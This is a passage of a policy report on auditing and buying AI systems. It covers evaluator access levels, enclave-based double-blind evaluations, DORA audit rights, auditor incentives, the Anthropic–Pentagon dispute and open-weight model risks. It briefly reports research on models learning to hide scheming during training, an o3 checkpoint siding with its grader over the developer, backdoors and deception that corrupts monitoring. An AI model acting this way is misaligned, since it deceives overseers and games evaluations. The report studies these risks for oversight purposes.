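*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing is easy to repeat, carries less risk of leaks, and shows how the system behaves, regardless of its documentation. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit may still be too little for a rigorous one. For a city's chatbot, black-box tests and good records would usually be enough. Checking a developer's claim that its model can't help build a weapon requires deeper access, because one missed failure could be disastrous.

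Access has improved since then, but slowly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some evaluators could now read a model's written reasoning and some had more time, but many still got only days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a model with a significant jump in abilities. They suggest white-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step-change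 in abilities, or a case where the release decision depends on the results.

In July 2026 Apollo went further and proposed that outsiders examine the training run. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so even full access to the finished model could mislead auditors. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an experiment by Apollo on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader over the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. The run had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product on sale, but they suggest an auditor can learn something from earlier versions that the final one wouldn't reveal.

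### A proposal with four levels

Miles Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. Brundage previously led policy research at OpenAI and runs the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The plan defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with relevant standards.

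The plan covers whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about the others. An auditor might approve a developer's public chatbot while a version made for one large customer runs with weaker safeguards. The same model can also become riskier when it gets a new tool or someone relaxes a filter. Auditors would therefore state the conditions their conclusions depend on, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed.

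The plan sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What could still escape | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months with one system: black-box access to several versions, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
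| AAL-2 | Months: grey-box access, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years: white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
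| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI was far too short and narrow to qualify as AAL-2.

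Brundage and colleagues admit that the costs are loose estimates, but even so, a private audit of a developer would be too expensive for most buyers. An AAL-1 audit would use up most or all of the $400,000 margin that the developer earned on the $1 million contract in the earlier example. Brundage and colleagues instead want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence. Several of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that could be hired to do the audits and so could benefit from the recommendation for more of them, but the levels are still useful for describing what an audit covered.

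### Developers' objections, and a test of one reply

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible words can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Audits also take staff time, and a long one could delay a release.

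The usual answer to security concerns is to let auditors use the model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run white-box tests on the developer's machines, or a secure room on its premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may be a greater threat to trade secrets than auditors, because developers regularly recruit from one another. That is fair, but auditors still increase the number of people who know the secrets. Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal backing, a developer may have less leverage over auditors than over its own staff.

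To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. Apollo argues that outsiders could examine a model during training, so their work need not delay its release. Both suggestions leave open the question of who pays.

Evaluators have secrets of their own, because a developer that saw their private test questions could train on them. In August 2026 Google, AVERI and several partners announced a test of a way to protect both sides, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe. It used a secure enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, and worked roughly as follows:

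1. One party starts a cloud computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory.
2. The computer produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and both parties compare it with the hash they expect.
3. Google sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code before anything runs.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

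AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on unused questions from the industry group MLCommons about hazards such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier 2024 trial used only public material, including the very old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

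In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Believing this depends partly on trusting Google, because AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some proprietary code the model used, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. The arrangement should reassure an evaluator worried about accidental leaks, but one who suspected Google of cheating would want outside verification.

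Trask and colleagues report that the enclave slowed the computing by less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort, so repeating the exercise for every customer would still be a lot of work. The pilot also ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so buyers learned that the method works but nothing about the model. The pilot made black-box testing more secure but no deeper, because the evaluators saw only the model's answers.

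A city that wants to verify a promise about data use can avoid much of this argument, because it needs logs and interviews rather than model weights. A supplier can't easily claim that a list of who opened the city's files would help an attacker build a rival model.

### One supplier, thousands of customers

If each of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 larger customers sent auditors for three days a year, Anthropic would host about 143 audit teams on an average working day, assuming 250 working days a year. Most teams would ask the same questions, and each would bring more outsiders near other customers' data. Suppliers are right to refuse this, but they should offer an alternative.

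| Substitute | Who does the checking | What the buyer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body the supplier hires | The supplier has a working system for managing AI risks | It doesn't show that any particular model is safe |
| Shared report, such as SOC 2 | An accounting or assessment firm the supplier hires | Which controls the firm examined, and what it found | The supplier largely decides what the report covers |
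| Pooled audit | An auditor that a group of customers hires | Answers to the group's own questions | The customers have to agree on those questions and on who pays |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A supplier can meet the standard and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong deadlines, because the certifier checks whether the supplier has a process for finding and handling such faults, not how many the chatbot has.

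A SOC 2 report gives more detail about a supplier's controls, mainly those for security. A Type 1 report examines the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over several months. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for instance, covers one of the evaluator's own platforms as of 1 August 2025. A buyer should check that the report covers the product it is buying, read the exceptions, and prefer Type 2.

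Some newer certificates add tests of the AI itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter. This is a clear improvement on testing management alone, though a hosted model can change several times in a quarter. Desai has a commercial interest because her firm sells AI assurance.

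A pooled audit is the closest substitute for a buyer's own inspection. If 300 public agencies split a $600,000 audit equally, each would pay $2,000. The supplier would host one team instead of 300, and the agencies could choose the auditor and set the questions. However, an agency that pays nothing may benefit almost as much as one that contributes, particularly if the findings become public. A cooperative contract could address this by adding a small audit fee to every purchase. Each city would still have to test its own chatbot, because a pooled audit of the developer wouldn't show whether an integrator had loaded last year's benefit rules.

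### Banks' audit rights under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lists what banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. These firms therefore don't have to rely on bargaining power to obtain an audit clause. The strictest requirements in Article 30 cover services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, operations or legal compliance. A model that helps to approve loans might qualify, but one that summarises internal emails probably would not.

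For a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. They may also copy relevant documents on site. No other contract term may restrict these rights, so a separate clause can't rule out site visits, for example. The parties must set out the scope, procedure and frequency of inspections, and the supplier must cooperate fully with them.

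Article 30 also lets the parties agree on another form of assurance if one bank's inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients. The more detailed rules under DORA let banks use pooled audits, certificates and the supplier's own audit reports. For critical or important functions, however, a bank may not rely on certificates and supplier reports alone over time. This is a sensible compromise, because the supplier can offer a shared report first and the bank keeps the right to visit if the report is inadequate.

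DORA changes the negotiation because a supplier that refuses the audit clause can't lawfully serve a bank's critical functions, so it risks losing a whole class of customers rather than one $1 million contract. But legislators wrote the law to keep financial services running, and it doesn't specify how to audit a model's training or behaviour. It also regulates the bank's contract with its direct supplier, so a bank that buys through an integrator can audit the developer only if the integrator's own contract with the developer allows it. A city could copy the wording of Article 30, but a supplier would be free to refuse because DORA wouldn't apply.

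### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

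The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

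Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the character of the auditors, made the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so this is not a 21 per cent fall.) The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far over the limit.

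Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The conflict of interest applies readily to AI, because a developer that hires its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The warning about price probably applies too. If a firm offers to audit a frontier developer for $20,000, a buyer should ask which tests the audit would omit.

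Repeat checks would work for some AI findings. A second team could re-run a random fifth of the first auditor's tests, or re-read a fifth of the logs it sampled. If the first auditor had falsified ten findings, the second team would have an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of them. The supplier would have to preserve the exact model version, because a changed model could produce different results and make an honest auditor look fraudulent.

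Other conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce. Pollution can be measured against a legal limit, but there is no agreed threshold for when a model is safe enough. Random assignment needs enough competent auditors, and few people can audit a frontier developer. Most importantly, honest reports led to lower pollution in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a factory. A city that receives an honest report on a model may be able to do no more than withhold part of a monthly fee.

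AI developers still mostly choose who assesses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors. Brundage has suggested that developers might pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers, but several, including Google DeepMind, give it free use of their models. It took no payment for the August pilot.

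New laws provide for AI audits but have yet to address the incentives behind them. Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. California has created a register of AI auditors and barred unregistered firms from auditing, while Virginia is studying a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A White House accord with leading developers in September 2026 also calls for outside assessors, but Desai notes that it doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Gujarat's old rules had a similar flaw, even though they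 required auditors to be certified and threatened dishonest ones with the loss of their certificates.

A group of public buyers could try the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a law. The GovAI Coalition, for example, could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each integrator, and pay a fixed fee from a shared fund. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the checks. It would be best to start with integrators that depend on government customers, because they have more to lose by refusing an audit than a frontier developer does, and they should cost much less to audit.

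## When a buyer wants a supplier's safety restrictions removed

The buyers described so far mostly want more safeguards than their suppliers offer, but a buyer can use the same bargaining power to get fewer. This is sometimes reasonable, because a restriction that suits the general public can be wrong for an expert. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

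The Pentagon's request was harder to settle because Anthropic thought the restrictions were necessary, while the Pentagon thought Anthropic should not be the one to set them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two limits on paper

Anthropic protects commercial Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a policy that forbids certain uses. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy was also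 looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a person making the decision).

Anthropic could not technically enforce those two limits or see how the Pentagon used the model. Deleting them from the contract would have permitted the uses they prohibited but left the model's weights unchanged, so refusals that came from training would probably have remained. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

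The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's limits as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From a contract to an exclusion

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop everything except the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

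On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every one of the department's contracts for AI services. GSA's March draft would have done something similar for civilian agencies by including a licence for any lawful government purpose.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats conflict, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential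 to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

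The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close". The Pentagon's chief information officer still ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while the appeals court gives 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

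Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It sued in California on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

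### Two laws and two results

| | Section 3252 (title 10 of the US Code) | Section 4713 (title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | Any person, as the majority read it |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
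| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September |

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post.

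The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version in future. Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext.

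She ruled for Anthropic on two constitutional claims as well. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and cited Hegseth's attack on its "arrogance" and complaints in the memo about its conduct in the press. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before losing the right to compete for federal work. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

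In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology industry association CCIA, explains that the outcome depended on two ordinary verbs. In the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to provide it, neither of which requires a bad motive. A supplier that openly limits what its model does can therefore be a supply-chain risk even if its reasons are good, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble".

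Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also thought Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of it. On notice, the majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because Anthropic had been able to respond after the exclusion and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind.

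Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She drew the same conclusion from the law's legislative history. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Her reading fits the list of verbs better, because "maliciously introduce unwanted function" would be an odd phrase in a law that applied regardless of motive. But Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 definition, so the majority has a serious argument too.

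The difference between the two definitions explains much of the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the definitions don't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin reviewed the president's and Hegseth's public statements as official acts in their own right, and interpreted the designation in light of them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, and found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused an essential contract term. The refusal is hard to separate from Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's demand, because the company announced the refusal and made the criticism in the same public statement.

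On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, and that Anthropic received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small number for a forecast. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

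### Who should set the limits

Voters can remove a government that misuses AI in war, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but they have no comparable control over Anthropic. If every supplier set its own limits, what the armed forces could do would depend on whose model they used. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the Secretary of War.

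The Pentagon also had practical reasons to worry about a supplier's limits. Michael's memo cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record connect this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that anyone had tried to stop the use. Still, an officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand what the contract allows. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If his account is accurate, the proposal would have worked poorly in an emergency.

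In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This argument is about dependency and doesn't accuse Anthropic of planning sabotage. The appeals court majority similarly feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

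This fear is reasonable, but much of it applies to any developer. Every developer trains its own new versions, and the research on undetectable backdoors shows that a buyer's tests can't rule out a hidden change. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its limits openly, and a supplier planning secret sabotage would have had more reason to sign. Excluding Anthropic therefore does little to protect the Pentagon against hidden changes by the suppliers it still uses.

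A developer may also know that its model is too unreliable for some lawful uses. Amodei made this argument about weapons, telling the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon does its own testing and might reach a different conclusion, but ignoring the warning would be unwise.

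Anthropic defended the surveillance limit partly on grounds of reliability, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That is a judgement about what the law should be, and the Pentagon's case for leaving such judgements to elected officials is stronger here. A company can still decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, especially when the customer can buy elsewhere.

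Both sides could therefore have walked away. It is less clear whether the government may do more to a supplier than stop buying from it. The Pentagon had a plausible reason for wanting a broader exclusion, since a contractor could otherwise bring Claude back into the Pentagon's systems. Lin was not persuaded, because ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The president's ban and Hegseth's boycott are much harder to defend. The ban covered civilian agencies with no role in national security, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

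Punishing one supplier may also discourage others from setting limits. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that professional debate about dangerous uses would suffer. These groups had an interest in the case, and their fears are weaker evidence than a developer dropping a restriction would be, but the incentive for suppliers to set fewer limits is clear enough.

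A contract could have dealt with some of the practical worries on both sides. The developer could promise not to alter or withdraw a deployed version, and to keep supplying the service for a fixed period after any dispute. The two sides could define the forbidden uses by example, so that nobody had to phone for clarification during an operation, and have an independent team test the model on the disputed tasks once a year. If the model passed, the developer would have to lift the limit it had justified by saying the model was unreliable. None of this would satisfy a buyer that objects in principle to any limit beyond those in the law.

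### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and none had raised such concerns. His January directive covered every AI services contract, so a developer that has signed one since has presumably accepted "any lawful use".

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly includes a "safety layer", a term that usually means filters or other checks around a model. Lin's order mentions the layer only because Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is poor evidence of what the layer does.

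Whether such a layer restrains the Pentagon depends on who controls it. If OpenAI does, the Pentagon again depends on a supplier that can stop a model from doing what an officer asks, which is close to what it objected to in Anthropic's case. If the Pentagon does, it can presumably switch the layer off. Either way, the layer could still prevent accidents. Anyone comparing the rivals' terms would also need to know whether the contract itself forbids any lawful use, because an update can remove a filter, while changing a contract term normally requires both parties' consent.

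### What the break cost each side

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, just under 2 per cent of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2025 and about 0.1 per cent at the latest annualised figure. By the rough estimate of bargaining power used earlier, Anthropic could afford to refuse the buyer's demand.

The Pentagon had more power than that estimate suggests because it could threaten Anthropic's revenue from other customers as well as from its own contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner, which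 had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

These estimates come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing harm. Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, but the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Lin had suspended most of the measures by then, so the growth doesn't show that they would have been harmless. The surviving exclusion can also affect business it doesn't legally cover. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

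The Pentagon gave up a model whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other AI providers by June, and that its offices and contractors had until 29 September to remove all Anthropic software. The move also hurt contractors, whose trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to rebuild. The financial cost is unclear, as is any difference in quality between Claude and its replacements.

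Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, after the company announced its Mythos model, senior White House officials discussed working with it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Anthropic's bargaining power came from having a product that was hard to replace, and was probably greatest where Mythos could do something that rival models could not.

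Neither side gave way, so Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Those limits apply only to Anthropic's own models, so the Pentagon could still turn to suppliers willing to accept its terms and use their models for the purposes Anthropic prohibits. A city that wanted a restriction removed would have far less power than the Pentagon, because it could stop buying from the supplier but couldn't order other companies to do the same.

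## Using a model without a contract with its developer

The Pentagon could threaten to take its money elsewhere, but an organisation that downloads an open-weight model pays the developer nothing, so it has no fee to withhold and no contract to enforce. A buyer can be in much the same position when a product contains a model whose origin the supplier doesn't disclose. People subject to a system that an employer, school or agency chose have even less influence, because they usually have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

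### Why American companies download Chinese models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of the Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap, worked well enough and spread widely before the US government reacted. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

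IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two of the companies use the models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

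The companies use these models because they are cheap, perform nearly as well as the leading closed models, and can be adapted to a company's own data. The highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees' chairs don't dispute any of this, and they want the government to support an American alternative.

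### How strong the security case is

The most common objection, that a Chinese company will receive users' data, is weak when the model runs on American servers. IANS reports that the committees accept that hosting it there substantially reduces the risk.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason for caution. The chairs warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, which is consistent with the research on backdoors. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs cite independent research in which some of the models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. This could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, so it doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, but the insecure code is a problem for a company that ships it whatever the cause.

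If a company runs its own copy of a downloaded model, the developer can't change it remotely. This protection is valuable, but it also means the developer can't repair the copy. A downloaded model is also somewhat easier to inspect than a hosted one, but the methods for finding a backdoor in weights are still poor, and few companies have staff who could use them.

The comparison with Huawei looks too strong given DoorDash's own evidence. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A developer also cannot switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so the risk of dependence lies mostly in future versions. The chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting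 foreign access to its most advanced models. They are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

The chairs' case also concerns how Chinese developers built their models. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six developers of breaking American companies' terms of use by collecting answers from those companies' models and training on them. This is a serious grievance for the American developers, but a company can learn very little from it about whether its downloaded copy is safe.

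The chairs' proposed ban is narrower than their rhetoric suggests. It would cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a waiver process, and would leave most private companies free to choose. This scope is reasonable because a hidden flaw could do great damage in software that controls a power grid, but much less in a program that summarises support calls and has no other access.

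### Running a downloaded model

Suppose a city's own technology staff want to use an open-weight model to summarise benefit case files. No supplier will do the checking, so they have to work through five steps themselves.

Staff should download the model from the developer's own page, because websites that host models also carry copies that strangers have altered or compressed to run on cheaper machines. Files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened, so staff should insist on a format that holds only numbers. They should also read the licence, which may restrict commercial use or the size of organisation that can use the model.

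The city should verify its copy of the model by checking that the hash and, if there is one, the signature match those the developer published. A compressed copy will never match, because compression changes the weights. The city can either compress the verified original itself or treat whoever made the compressed copy as another supplier to investigate.

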